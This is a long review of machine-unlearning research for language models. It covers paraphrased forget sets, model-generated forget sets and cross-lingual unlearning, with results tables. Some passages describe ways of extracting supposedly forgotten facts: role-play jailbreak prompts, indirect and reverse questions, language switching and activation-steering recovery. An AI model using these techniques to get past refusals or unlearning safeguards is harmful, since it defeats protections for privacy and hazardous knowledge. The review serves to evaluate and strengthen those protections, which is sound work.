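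This test is much stricter than asking each question once. After five passes through the forget set without paraphrases, RMU's worst-case leakage was 43 points higher than its leakage on the original questions alone.

Singh and colleagues also introduced their own unlearning method, JensUn. Like refusal training, it teaches the model to reply "No idea", but it uses a different loss, the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

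JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

P is the model's predicted distribution over the next token, and Q puts all the probability on the next token of "No idea". KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The result lies between 0 and log 2 (about 0.69) per token.

The upper limit is useful because a model asked about Salem initially gives "No idea" a very low probability, so the usual refusal loss would start very large and could dominate the retain term. The lower limit stops the forget term from decreasing without bound, as it can in gradient ascent. The retain term uses the same divergence to compare the model with its original version, so it starts at zero and grows only if training changes the model's predictions on the retain set.

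Unlearning with five training paraphrases of each question reduced the worst-case leakage of a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model from 76% to 0% for JensUn, 2% for GradDiff, 6% for NPO, 12% for RMU and 32% for SimNPO. These results alone don't show that the paraphrases caused the reductions.

### The same number of training steps without paraphrases

Singh and colleagues compared unlearning with and without paraphrases, training the model on each fact sixty times in both cases. With paraphrases, the model went through the forget set ten times, seeing six wordings of each question (the original and five paraphrases) on every pass. Without them, it went through the original questions sixty times.

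| Method | Worst-case leakage, original wording only | Worst-case leakage, with paraphrases | Retain accuracy, original wording only | Retain accuracy, with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Before unlearning* | 76% | 76% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| JensUn | 0% | 0% | 50.4% | 56.0% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 2% | 48.8% | 46.8% |
| NPO | 3% | 6% | 14.1% | 44.8% |
| RMU | 19% | 12% | 59.4% | 59.1% |
| SimNPO | 29% | 32% | 45.4% | 50.4% |

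Gradient ascent without a retain term also reached 0% in both cases, but only by destroying the model, whose retain accuracy fell to zero as well.

Almost none of the reduction in leakage came from the paraphrases. JensUn and GradDiff eliminated all 76 points of leakage while training on one wording of each question. NPO removed 73 points without paraphrases and 70 with them, and SimNPO removed 47 without and 44 with. The test has 100 facts, so adding paraphrases changed the results for GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO by only two or three facts, which could easily be chance.

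RMU is the only method whose leakage appears to fall with paraphrases, by seven points, but the learning rate (the size of each training step) probably explains this. Singh and colleagues also ran RMU without paraphrases at several learning rates, and leakage was 19% at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 12% at 7 × 10⁻⁵. The run at the higher rate matches the one listed with paraphrases on every other measure reported for both (general knowledge, repetitiveness and response quality). The earlier version of the paper gave RMU's leakage with paraphrases as 19%, the same as without them.

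Other settings affected leakage much more than paraphrases. Without paraphrases, raising GradDiff's learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ reduced its leakage from 42% to 0%. A higher learning rate also reduced SimNPO's leakage from 29% to 8%, but its responses became almost useless. The choice of method also matters. On a different model, Phi-3 Mini, leakage ranged from 1% for NPO to 45% for SimNPO when every method used the same paraphrases.

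The amount of training also seems to matter. RMU's gap after five passes was 43 points, so its worst-case leakage was at least 43%. After sixty passes through the same wording, its worst-case leakage was 19%. Comparing ten passes with paraphrases to ten without them could therefore have made the paraphrases look effective.

This comparison has two limitations. First, JensUn and GradDiff already had no leakage without paraphrases, so their results could not have shown a benefit, though SimNPO had plenty of room to improve and did not. Second, the training and test paraphrases may be similar. Phi-4-mini wrote the training paraphrases and three other models wrote the test paraphrases, but one of those three, Phi-3.5-mini, belongs to the same family as Phi-4-mini, and all four received the same prompt. Any resulting similarity would make training on paraphrases look better than it is, so it cannot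 explain why the paraphrases failed to help.

Paraphrasing may still have protected other knowledge with NPO, since retain accuracy was 44.8% with paraphrases and 14.1% without. But Singh and colleagues also paraphrased the retain questions, so the gain may have nothing to do with the forget set. The gain is also hard to reconcile with the earlier version of the paper, in which an NPO model trained in the same way scored only 16% on the retain questions it had trained on.

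### Why the two studies disagree

The length of the answers could account for much of the disagreement. TOFU's answers are full sentences with a shared pattern, so unlearning can suppress the pattern and miss the name. LPF's answers are a word or a short phrase, such as "Bridget Bishop" or "73s", with almost no template, so every step of unlearning acts on the fact itself. If this explanation is right, shortening the answers or applying the forget loss only to the name's tokens might produce the benefit that Yoon and colleagues found, but neither study tried either change.

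The models also learned the facts differently, since TOFU teaches each fact in a single wording, while the history in LPF appears in many wordings across the web. The studies measured different outcomes too. Yoon and colleagues mostly measured whether names return after further training, while Singh and colleagues' comparison measures whether facts leak when a question is reworded. JensUn did better than most methods in separate relearning tests, but all of the JensUn models in those tests had trained with paraphrases, so the tests do not isolate the paraphrases' effect.

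Paraphrases may also help more when training is short. They raised the success rate of Liu and colleagues' Recover-to-Forget, which makes only one update per request instead of training on the same wording sixty times.

Low leakage on LPF was also measured with only a limited range of questions. Fill-in-the-blank versions and hints added at most one point to the leakage of models trained without paraphrases, but these still ask for the same answer in much the same way. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, trained models on an adapted form of LPF about the Challenger disaster and tested them on 25 facts with a wider range of questions. On direct questions, including paraphrases, models trained with RMU revealed 4% of the facts. When the researchers added indirect questions, which referred to "the disaster of January 1986" instead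 of naming Challenger, the figure rose to 80%.

Reverse questions raised the worst-case leakage to 100% for RMU, 96% for NPO and 12% for JensUn. These questions are easier, since the answer is nearly always Challenger and the original model got all of them right. Adding the indirect questions, which don't have this weakness, left JensUn's leakage at 0% but raised NPO's from 16% to 28%.

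## Can a forget set be written from a topic's name alone?

An unlearning request may contain only a name. A publisher might ask a developer to remove the Harry Potter novels from a model, a safety team might ask the developer to remove biosecurity knowledge, and Mara Ilves might want all information about herself removed. None of these requests includes questions, answers or documents, and asking for them creates problems. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Anchors to Supervision* that people who upload private text for deletion expose it a second time. The developer also can't easily check whether an uploaded forget set contains somebody else's data or text designed to damage the model.

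A generator given only a name must supply the facts as well as the wording. It may leave out Mara Ilves's birthplace, so the model isn't trained to forget it. It may also write that she was born in Narva, which the model never learned. For a published work, a developer could retrieve real copies instead, as a method called CleanSlate does, but a field such as biosecurity has no single text to retrieve.

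### Writing a textbook in order to forget it

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, had GPT-4o-mini write the forget set as a textbook. Their method needs only the name of a topic:

1. The generator lists ten subfields of the topic.
2. For each subfield, it writes 20 bullet points for each of four audiences, from elementary school pupils to PhD students. This gives 800 bullet points.
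3. For each bullet point, it writes five chapters, or 4,000 in all.

A program then splits the chapters and keeps the 20,000 longest pieces. Zhu and colleagues call them sentences, but each published example is several sentences long. Some pieces are only loosely related to the topic. One in the biosecurity set is about how tea is a big part of daily life in many Asian cultures.

For biosecurity and cybersecurity, they compared the textbook with the text that experts had collected for the WMDP benchmark. They also tried filtered sets and keyword sets. The filtered sets consist of existing biology or computer science papers from large public collections. For the keyword sets, GPT-4o-mini stated one key fact about the topic at a time. For Harry Potter, they compared the textbook with excerpts from the novels.

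They unlearned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with RMU and two other methods, Representation Rerouting (RR) and Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). For each of the six combinations of model and method, they tried many settings and averaged the three with the best combined score:

score = ½ × (percentage fall in accuracy on the topic) + ½ × (average percentage change on general tests)

The general tests cover school mathematics, trivia and academic knowledge. If accuracy on the topic falls by 54% and the general results fall by 5%, the score is 24.5. The topic tests offer four options, so a model that knows nothing still gets about 25% right. A model that lost the topic completely and nothing else would therefore score about 32 on biosecurity, 22 on cybersecurity and 33 on Harry Potter. The averages over the six combinations were:

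| Forget set | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-collected text, or the novels | 22.5 | 15.0 | 15.9 |
| Textbook | 17.8 | 17.3 | 28.1 |
| Filtered papers | 14.5 | 7.4 | – |
| Keyword facts | 8.7 | 14.1 | – |

The textbook did better on average than the filtered and keyword sets. Zhu and colleagues describe it as comparable to expert text, but on biosecurity the expert text worked better in five of the six combinations. With RMU on Llama 3, accuracy fell from 71% to 28% with the expert text but only to 49% with the textbook.

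On cybersecurity, the textbook leads only because of one combination, in which unlearning on the expert text cut Mistral's mathematics score from 50% to 4%. Without that combination, the expert text leads by 17.6 to 16.8. But human-collected text isn't always good. Another set, which other researchers assembled from write-ups of hacking contests, averaged only 4.3.

The textbook's large lead on Harry Potter is less certain because some of the published figures conflict. In two of the six comparisons, the novels and the textbook have identical test results but different combined scores. In a third, the paper reports that unlearning on the novels reduced general ability by 38%, but the individual test results imply a drop of about 3%. Using the smaller drop would raise the novels' score from 14 to about 30. The textbook still leads by 4 to 23 points in the other three comparisons. Novels are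 mostly ordinary narrative English, so training against them may damage much more than knowledge of the plot.

### Does more varied text work better?

Zhu and colleagues designed the three steps to make the text more varied, and they measured the result with Self-BLEU. BLEU, a score from machine translation research, measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the rest of the same collection as the reference:

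Self-BLEU = (1/n) Σᵢ BLEU(tᵢ, all texts except tᵢ)

Here n is the number of texts and tᵢ is one of them. A value near 1 means that most phrases in each text also appear elsewhere in the collection, so higher values mean more repetition. The researchers removed the generation steps one after another and repeated the unlearning:

| Steps removed | Biosecurity: Self-BLEU | Score | Cybersecurity: Self-BLEU | Score | Harry Potter: Self-BLEU | Score |
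|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 17.8 | 0.81 | 17.3 | 0.78 | 28.1 |
| Bullet points | 0.88 | 13.5 | 0.88 | 17.4 | – | – |
| Bullet points and audiences | 0.90 | 12.7 | 0.90 | 17.8 | – | – |
| All, including subfields | 0.93 | 14.2 | 0.93 | 16.9 | 0.91 | 21.7 |

The text became more repetitive with each step removed. The most varied text gave the best average score on Harry Potter and biosecurity, but variety made almost no difference on cybersecurity, perhaps because there was little room for improvement. The two models answered only 42% and 47% of the cybersecurity questions correctly before unlearning, and with RMU and RR, every version of the textbook reduced this to between 24% and 28%, which is close to guessing.

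The biosecurity result is also weaker than the average suggests. With RMU, the most repetitive set beat the full textbook on both models. Most of the full textbook's advantage over that set comes from one combination, Llama 3 with RR, where the textbook scored 21.4 and the repetitive set scored 5.0. Without that combination, the average gap falls from 3.7 points to 1.1.

Self-BLEU also measures how varied the wording is, not how many facts the text covers. Ten very differently worded sentences about Mara Ilves's birthplace would get a low value despite covering only one fact, and ten facts written in the same sentence pattern would get a high one. Removing the list of subfields probably reduces the variety of both wording and facts, so the experiment can't show which matters.

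### Passages from the target model itself

For the RWKU benchmark, Jin and colleagues instead prompt the original model to describe each person and use its descriptions as the forget set. The original model also writes the questions for refusal training and, for DPO, a false description to use as the preferred answer. GPT-4 writes only the test questions, which it bases on Wikipedia.

Jin and colleagues checked the quality of these passages by comparing them with each person's Wikipedia text, using gradient ascent on all of the model's weights. On Phi-3 Mini, the overall score on questions about the person fell from 51.8 to 21.6 with the model's own passages, but only to 42.2 with Wikipedia. On Llama 3, both sets lowered this score from 79.6 to about 42, but the model's own passages did less harm to neighbouring knowledge, where the score fell from 90.7 to 79.0, compared with 68.1 for Wikipedia.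 They suggest that Wikipedia pages contain much irrelevant material, while a model's own descriptions stay closer to what it has memorised.

The test somewhat favours the model's own passages, because the researchers kept only questions that Llama 3 could already answer. Omitting a fact from the forget set doesn't affect the result if the model holds that fact but can't produce it even when asked directly. The passages also had little effect on the model's familiarity with the original wording. Llama 3's loss on Wikipedia extracts about the person rose only from 227 to 259 after training on its own descriptions, but to 1,641 after training on Wikipedia. Some of the larger rise was general damage, since the loss on unrelated extracts also rose, from 230 to 766.

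Singh and colleagues added paraphrases when unlearning their history questions, but thought RWKU didn't need them because its passages are already long and repetitive. The share of facts that leaked still rose sharply for several unlearning methods on Phi-3 Mini when they asked each RWKU question in nine paraphrased forms, with and without example questions in front. They did not test whether paraphrasing the passages would have reduced this leakage.

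### BiForget

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, turned the idea of letting the target model write into a fuller procedure called BiForget. They argue that a stronger outside model writes about what it knows itself, which may differ from what the target model knows. For a whole topic, BiForget works as follows:

1. The target model lists points within the topic, such as characters or concepts. These serve as seeds.
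2. It answers prompts about each seed, such as a request to explain the seed's significance in two or three sentences. GPT-5 wrote the prompt templates once, in advance. The program varies the randomness of the replies and discards any that are off topic.
3. The program probes for knowledge that ordinary prompts missed. It collects 1,000 replies to jailbreak prompts, which use role-play to get around refusals. It also has the model write 1,000 question-answer pairs, and keeps those in which even the least likely fifth of the tokens has a fairly high probability.

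The last filter comes from membership inference, the task of detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. The filter provides weak evidence here because the target model wrote the pairs, so a high probability may only mean that they are typical of its output.

A stopping rule decides when the second step has produced enough text. A separate model called SimCSE converts each text into a vector, and the program computes the average distance between all pairs:

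D = average over all pairs of (1 − cosine similarity)

After each batch of new texts, the program recomputes D and stops if D has changed by less than 0.001. The idea is that further text adds little once the variety stops changing.

This rule can stop too early. If a batch adds 100 texts to an existing 4,000, only about 5% of all pairs include a new text, so D would barely change even if every new text stated a fact that the earlier ones left out. The rule also doesn't involve checking the texts against a list of facts, so it can't reveal that Mara Ilves's birthplace is missing.

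For single statements, BiForget prompts the target model to rephrase each one from a different perspective or in a different style. On TOFU, variety usually stabilized after one rewrite per statement. Forget quality on the 1% version rose with all five unlearning methods (for example, from 0.27 to 0.33 with NPO), and utility changed by at most 0.02.

Xu and colleagues compared their topic sets with earlier ones on relevance, diversity and size. They measured relevance as the distance between the topic's name and the closest texts on a two-dimensional map of their vectors, so lower is better. They measured diversity with remote-clique, which reflects how far apart the texts' vectors are, and size as the number of 128-token chunks.

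| Topic | Forget set | Distance from topic | Diversity | Chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Novels | 36.4 | 0.53 | 8,401 |
| | Textbook | 48.1 | 0.53 | 20,806 |
| | BiForget | 14.9 | 0.58 | 4,122 |
| Biosecurity | Expert | 44.4 | 0.14 | 24,453 |
| | Textbook | 29.7 | 0.15 | 20,505 |
| | BiForget | 19.9 | 0.36 | 9,196 |
| Cybersecurity | Expert | 9.0 | 0.17 | 1,000 |
| | Textbook | 63.4 | 0.16 | 20,893 |
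| | BiForget | 49.4 | 0.32 | 9,403 |

BiForget's sets are the most diverse on all three topics and less than half the size of the textbooks. But closeness to a topic's name is a doubtful measure of quality, because BiForget's prompts contain that name and its texts may repeat it more often than a novel or a research paper would.

The results after unlearning are more informative. These are the percentages of WMDP questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, including results for OBLIVIATE, an earlier method by some of the same researchers:

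| Method | Biosecurity: expert | Textbook | BiForget | Cybersecurity: expert | Textbook | BiForget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Before unlearning* | 71.1 | 71.1 | 71.1 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| RMU | 28.4 | 33.0 | 26.5 | 26.3 | 27.2 | 28.6 |
| ELM | 32.2 | 60.2 | 29.3 | 27.1 | 45.3 | 33.9 |
| OBLIVIATE | 32.1 | 59.2 | 24.4 | 25.7 | 28.0 | 26.5 |

With every method, BiForget removed slightly more biosecurity knowledge than the expert text did. It removed slightly less cybersecurity knowledge, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the target model: it contained less knowledge of that topic and therefore generated a poorer forget set.

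Relevance and diversity did not predict these results well. The expert biosecurity text was slightly less diverse than the textbook and farther from the topic's name, yet all three methods removed more knowledge when they used it. Differences in tuning may matter as much as the text. With the same textbook and the same Llama 3 model, Zhu and colleagues reported biosecurity accuracy of 49% after RMU and 45% after ELM, while Xu and colleagues reported 33% after RMU and 60% after ELM.

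On Harry Potter, BiForget's advantage was in preserving other knowledge. With NPO and a retain term, scores on questions about the books were about the same for all three sets (12.4 for the novels, 12.5 for the textbook and 12.8 for BiForget). Utility was 20.8 with BiForget, 14.5 with the novels and 9.3 with the textbook, all far below the 74.5 of a model retrained without the books. The ranking was the same with the two other methods that preserved some utility, and in each case smaller sets preserved more. The larger sets may have meant more training steps, which alone could have caused the extra damage.

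The evidence for the probing step is also thin. Leaving it out worsened a privacy score from −15.1 to −24.5, where values between −5 and 5 are good, but that experiment used plain gradient ascent, which reduced the model's utility to zero.

### Who should write the forget set?

Xu and colleagues give a mathematical argument for the target model. Suppose g is the average gradient on the generated text, and g* is the average gradient on the original training text about the topic. Under certain assumptions:

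‖g − g*‖ ≤ L × W

W, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far the generated texts are from the original ones, and L is a constant. Xu and colleagues then assume that the target model's texts are closer to its training data than another model's, and conclude that these texts give a more accurate gradient. But that assumption is the point in dispute. Even if it holds, it only lowers the upper limit on the error, so the error itself may not be smaller.

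Their own comparison of generators covers only the relevance of Harry Potter text. The target model's text had a distance of 14.9, compared with 18.0 for Llama 3's and 19.7 for Qwen2.5's. Zhu and colleagues compared generators by how well their textbooks worked for unlearning with RR. When the target was Mistral, the biosecurity score (higher is better) was 29.0 with its own textbook, 21.5 with GPT-4o-mini's and 12.7 with Llama 3's. When the target was Llama 3, the score was 21.4 with GPT-4o-mini's textbook, 18.1 with Mistral's and 12.7 with its own. Llama 3 therefore wrote the least effective textbook for both models, including itself, so matching the target can't be all that matters. On Harry Potter, the choice of generator made almost no difference.

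A target model can also store facts that it doesn't output when prompted. Li and colleagues tried to draw out more of them with a method called MAGE. It prompts the target model about a person ten times and keeps the names and events that recur in at least a fifth of the replies, or 30% on TOFU. It then prompts the model about each of these in connection with the person to build a network of associations. The model uses linked pairs in the network to generate questions whose answer is always the person's name, such as "Which artist released Blank Space in 2014?"

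Li and colleagues compared MAGE with DirectQA, which asks the target model to write questions and answers about the person and keeps those it can verify itself. They used Llama 2 and roughly the same number of training steps for each set. On eight people from RWKU, NPO reduced the score on questions about them from 67.8 to 33.0 with MAGE and to 36.9 with a set that GPT-4o had written from Wikipedia, but left it at 68.4 with DirectQA. The way a developer questions the target model therefore seems to matter more than whether the text comes from that model or from an outside source. But MAGE also lowered the score on neighbouring knowledge, from 69.0 to 40.4.

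To see what self-questioning misses, Li and colleagues checked eight attributes from TOFU's author profiles. MAGE at least partly recovered six of them and DirectQA two. MAGE missed the parents' occupations, which DirectQA found, and neither recovered gender. After unlearning with NPO, the average probability of the original answers was 0.07 when the forget set came from MAGE, 0.04 when it was TOFU's own questions, and 0.44 when it came from DirectQA.

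An outside generator is more likely to include facts the target model never learned, but false or unfamiliar statements may do less harm than missing facts. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 label MAGE's RWKU questions as correct or incorrect, then varied the share of correct ones from 0% to 100%, which hardly changed the results of gradient ascent. By contrast, forgetting weakened when they lowered the required coverage of knowledge about the person from 90%.

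The format of the questions may explain why errors mattered so little. Every answer is the person's name, so even a question about a song that Taylor Swift never released trains the model not to answer "Taylor Swift". This may suppress the name without removing the facts about her. An error in the answer itself would matter more. If the forget set wrongly gave "Narva" as the answer to where Mara Ilves was born, gradient ascent would leave the correct answer, "Tartu", untouched.

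A developer could also combine the two sources. Jin and colleagues did so for RWKU's test questions. They had GPT-4 write questions from Wikipedia, then kept those that Llama 3 could answer. The same procedure could produce a forget set. The outside text would supply facts that the target model doesn't produce on its own, and the filter would remove those it never learned. The filter would have to use the target model itself, because even related models differ in what they recall. Li and colleagues found that Llama 3 readily connected Taylor Swift with her full name, Taylor Alison Swift, while Llama 2 did not.

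## Do translations make forgetting hold across languages?

A translation changes more of a fact's wording than a paraphrase does. "Mara Ilves was born in Tartu" and its Russian version, "Мара Ильвес родилась в Тарту", use different alphabets, so training that makes "Tartu" less probable does not act directly on "Тарту". Forgetting could still spread across languages if the model stores the fact once and expresses it separately in each language. If it doesn't spread, a user can recover the birthplace by switching languages, and the developer has to add translations to the forget set.

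### Parallel forget sets

The first attempt came in June 2024 from Choi, Min and Choo (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*. They made the multilingual model BLOOM unlearn a set of texts in English only, and its ability to predict the same texts in other languages barely fell. Their remedy was a parallel forget set, which contains the same items in each of Z languages, with a parallel retain set to match. The loss is then an average over languages:

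L = (1/Z) Σ_z [L(forget, z) + α × L(retain, z)]

Their method, LingTea, picks a language at random for each piece of training text, so a run takes about as long as unlearning in one language. The forget term is gradient ascent. The retain term allows for the model being better at some languages than others:

L(retain) = κ × (distance from the original model) + (1 − κ) × (next-word prediction loss)

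Here κ is the average probability that the original model gives to the correct next tokens. The new model mostly copies the original when κ is high, as it usually is in English, and learns more from the retain text itself when κ is low.

LingTea reduced the three-billion-parameter BLOOM's accuracy on fill-in-the-blank facts in nine languages. Accuracy fell from 50% to 20% in English, from an average of 24% to 6% in five other well-resourced languages, and from an average of 15% to 7% in Catalan, Hindi and Bengali. Unlearning one language at a time usually removed more than unlearning all nine together. The largest gap was for English on the smallest XGLM model, where accuracy fell from 28% to 5% with English alone but only to 25% with all nine languages mixed. Random sampling divides the training steps among the languages, which may explain much of this gap.

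Choi and colleagues also trained BLOOM to forget 32 ordinary sentences in ten languages, but that experiment is harder to interpret because BLOOM had no special memory of the sentences to begin with. Before unlearning, it correctly predicted 35.8% of the tokens in the English sentences to be forgotten and 36.6% in sentences kept for testing.

### The language of learning and the language of unlearning

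A model may have learned about Mara Ilves from Estonian newspapers, while the developer writes the forget set in English. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) separately varied the language the model learned the facts in and the language of the forget set. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate TOFU into German, Turkish, Russian and Chinese. German shares a language family and a script with English, Turkish shares only the script, Russian shares only the family, and Chinese shares neither.

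They taught the authors to Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B in one or more languages, then made the models unlearn two of the authors (1%) in one or more languages and asked about them in all five languages. The main unlearning method was DPO. A separate language model scored each reply from 0 to 100 by how far the reply and the true answer implied each other. Human reviewers checked a sample of these judgements and agreed with 89% of them.

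The table below shows how much Qwen could still answer in the language in which it learned the facts. The figures are the starting scores minus the average drops across five choices of authors.

| Learned in | Before unlearning | Unlearned in English | German | Turkish | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 3 | 76 | 77 | 80 | 86 |
| German | 90 | 49 | 4 | 82 | 80 | 87 |
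| Turkish | 99 | 44 | 70 | 4 | 83 | 82 |
| Russian | 95 | 85 | 84 | 92 | 5 | 89 |
| Chinese | 82 | 82 | 84 | 88 | 84 | 5 |

Unlearning worked every time in the language the facts were learned in, but mostly failed in other languages. English was a partial exception. Unlearning in English removed about half of what Qwen had learned in German or Turkish, but had no effect on facts learned in Chinese. In a single run on Gemma, English unlearning spread further, taking facts learned in Turkish from 91 to 8 but leaving those learned in Chinese at 49.

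The first row is weak evidence that a developer needs to unlearn only in the language of learning. After learning and unlearning in English, Qwen scored no more than 10 in any other language, but it had scored at most 15 in those languages before unlearning, so there was little to remove. These low scores also understate how much the model had learned. When Xiang and colleagues asked the English-taught model questions in German and told it to answer in English, its score rose by 61 points. It could evidently process the question and retrieve the answer, but not express it in German. They report these gains only for models before unlearning, so it is unclear whether asking in German for an English answer would get around English unlearning.

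Xiang and colleagues' measurements of the model's activations fit this account. For the same question, activations before and after unlearning are nearly the same through about the first two-thirds of the layers and diverge in the last third, where the model prepares words in a particular language. If unlearning mostly changes that last stage, unlearning in English should have little effect on answers in Chinese. Similar activations don't prove that the model still retrieves the same fact, however, and they describe the pattern as suggestive.

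### One unlearning language or several

Information about a well-known person usually reaches a model in many languages. To imitate this, the researchers taught Qwen the authors in all five languages and compared different unlearning sets. The scores that remained were:

| Unlearned in | English | German | Turkish | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nothing* | 95 | 95 | 92 | 97 | 100 |
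| English | 7 | 50 | 43 | 78 | 92 |
| German | 56 | 11 | 64 | 76 | 92 |
| Turkish | 63 | 65 | 5 | 86 | 95 |
| Russian | 82 | 82 | 81 | 12 | 93 |
| Chinese | 84 | 82 | 79 | 79 | 10 |
| English, German, Turkish | 1 | 1 | 3 | 34 | 42 |
| English, German, Russian | 1 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 32 |
| German, Russian, Chinese | 11 | 1 | 28 | 1 | 1 |
| English, Russian, Chinese | 1 | 11 | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| All five | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

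A developer who unlearned and tested only in English might conclude from the score of 7 that the model had forgotten the material, even though it still answered almost every question in Chinese. Adding translations into all five languages to the forget set closed this gap. Adding translations into only three also reduced leakage in the two held-out languages.

Xiang and colleagues always trained for five passes through the forget set, so unlearning in five languages apparently took five times as many updates as unlearning in one. In Singh and colleagues' experiment with paraphrases, extra training on the original wording did as well as training on new wordings. Extra English training seems less likely to do as well as translations, because English unlearning had already lowered the English score to 7 while the Chinese score stayed at 92. A longer English-only run would settle the question,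 but Xiang and colleagues did not try one.

The sets of three languages are the same size, so they can be compared fairly. Unlearning in English, German and Turkish, which all use the Latin alphabet, left 34 in Russian and 42 in Chinese. Unlearning in English, Russian and Chinese, which cover all three scripts, left 11 in German and 17 in Turkish. These are averages on Qwen, and they are uncertain, with margins of 8 to 20 points on the held-out languages. One run on Gemma gave a similar result. The Latin-script set left 45 in Russian and 52 in Chinese, while the set with one language per script left 17 in German and 3 in Turkish.

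The additional languages did little harm to knowledge of the retained authors. Unlearning in all five languages lowered Qwen's retain score by about one point in each, while unlearning in English alone lowered the English score by three. The retain set was also in every unlearning language, which probably helped. However, these scores cover only the invented authors and don't measure how well the model still writes Turkish or answers other questions in it. Lizzo and Heck report that Lu and Koehn did observe damage in unrelated languages in a study of misinformation in multilingual models.

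Xiang and colleagues also tried to reverse the forgetting without further training. They unlearned a different group of authors from a copy of the original model and measured the average change in its activations. They then subtracted this change from the activations of the model under test while it answered questions. This restored over half of the lost English score on Qwen and about 90% on Gemma. Subtracting a change measured on English questions also recovered facts in the other four languages. Since the change came from unlearning other authors, it could not have contained the answers, so the unlearned model must still have held them.

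This is less alarming as an attack because computing the direction requires the original model, and anyone who has that can ask it the questions directly. The researchers also used the forgotten questions themselves to choose the strength of the intervention, in order to estimate the most it could recover. They did not compare recovery after unlearning in one language with recovery after unlearning in several. Translations clearly widen the range of questions that the model refuses, but it remains unknown whether they also make the facts harder to restore.

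### Hindi, Chinese and the Latin alphabet

In January 2026, Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, tested a wider range of methods on TOFU in English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese. They added versions of the Hindi and Chinese in Latin letters, which separate the effect of script from that of language. Their forget set had 10% of the authors, and a model passed if its forget quality was above 0.1. (Forget quality is again a p-value, so above the threshold a higher number isn't a measure of how much less the model leaks.)

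Gradient ascent, GradDiff, DPO, NPO and two other methods failed this test in every transfer between English and Spanish. Many also severely reduced the model's utility. On Llama 3, unlearning in English with NPO reduced utility in Spanish from 0.59 to 0.09. Only UNLEARN, which Lizzo and Heck had developed themselves, passed. It finds the directions in the model's weights that encode the forget set, separates them from directions that other tasks use, and removes them.

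Even with UNLEARN, transfer was uneven. These are the forget-quality results for Llama 3:

| Unlearned in | English | Spanish | Italian | Hindi | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.197 | 0.249 | 0.040 | 0.174 |
| Hindi | 0.002 | 0.00004 | 0.0000009 | 0.154 | 0.090 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.112 | 0.072 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.187 |

Unlearning in English carried over to Spanish and Italian but not to Hindi in its own script. Unlearning in Hindi did not carry over to any of the three European languages. Rewriting the same Hindi in Latin letters was just enough for forgetting to carry over to English. The multilingual model Aya 23 showed the same asymmetry: English unlearning scored 0.046 when tested in Chinese, and Chinese unlearning scored 0.0005 when tested in English. The third model, Mixtral, was so poor at Chinese that it failed even when unlearned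 and tested in Chinese.

Lizzo and Heck then unlearned in every version except one and tested on the one they had left out. They report an improvement for every held-out language, but their figures don't always show one. On Aya 23, the combined set scored 0.165 in Spanish, below the 0.248 from English alone. Most held-out languages had already passed after unlearning in the best single language. The combination turned a fail into a pass only for Hindi on Llama 4 (from 0.085 to 0.123) and Chinese in Latin letters on the newer Mistral model, Magistral (from 0.092 to 0.180). In both cases, the forget set appears to have included the same language in its other script, so neither shows forgetting in a wholly unseen language.

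Translations gave a stronger result when Lizzo and Heck used them with UNLEARN, which can extract weight directions for each language and find those that all the languages share. When they removed only the shared directions from Aya 23, the model passed the forgetting test in every language. Removing the directions specific to one language mainly affected that language. The developer still needs a parallel forget set to find the shared directions, but would not depend on refusals spreading from one language to another.

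Nobody else has yet confirmed these results, and the January paper has some inconsistencies, such as giving two values, 0.334 and 0.215, for what looks like the same English test on Mixtral. In October 2026, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) presented the Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23 results again to make an argument about evaluation. It argues that a developer who tests in one language can claim only that the model behaves as if it had forgotten in that language. A privacy claim requires tests along other "access paths" to the same fact, such as translations, other scripts and deliberate attacks. The argument is sound, but the paper adds no independent evidence on how well translations work.

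### Which languages to include

If a fact appeared in only one or two languages in the training data, it should be unlearned in those languages. Qwen learned some facts in English, German and Russian only. Unlearning in all three brought the score in each language to 4 or less, but the German score was still 30 when German was left out, and the English score was still 34 when English was left out. A forget set for an Estonian novelist should therefore start with Estonian, even if the developer and most users work in English.

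Developers rarely know where a model learned something, so the results support using every language that the model handles well, the only choice that brought all five scores close to zero. The model lost few of the facts it was meant to keep, at least for two authors. That loss may grow, since a forget set in ten languages has ten times as many examples, and Choi and colleagues found that LingTea stopped making progress when they increased the number of items to be forgotten up to fourfold.

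Unlearning in one language per script is a reasonable fallback when translation or training is too expensive. On this evidence, English is the best choice for the Latin script, because replacing it with German raised the remaining score in Turkish from 17 to 28. Choosing by language family has less support. Unlearning in English, German and Russian, which are all Indo-European, left a score of 32 in Chinese but only 13 in Turkish, which is not Indo-European but uses the Latin alphabet. The test set should still include the remaining languages, because a score of 17 in Turkish is a substantial leak.

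### When a translation is a failed variant

Translation adds errors that English paraphrases avoid, especially in names. Tartu was once called Dorpat in German, and a generator might use the old name when the model had learned the modern one. A Chinese translation has to write "Ilves" by sound, and several combinations of characters would work. If the generator uses a spelling that wasn't in the model's training data, the question no longer identifies the person the model learned about.

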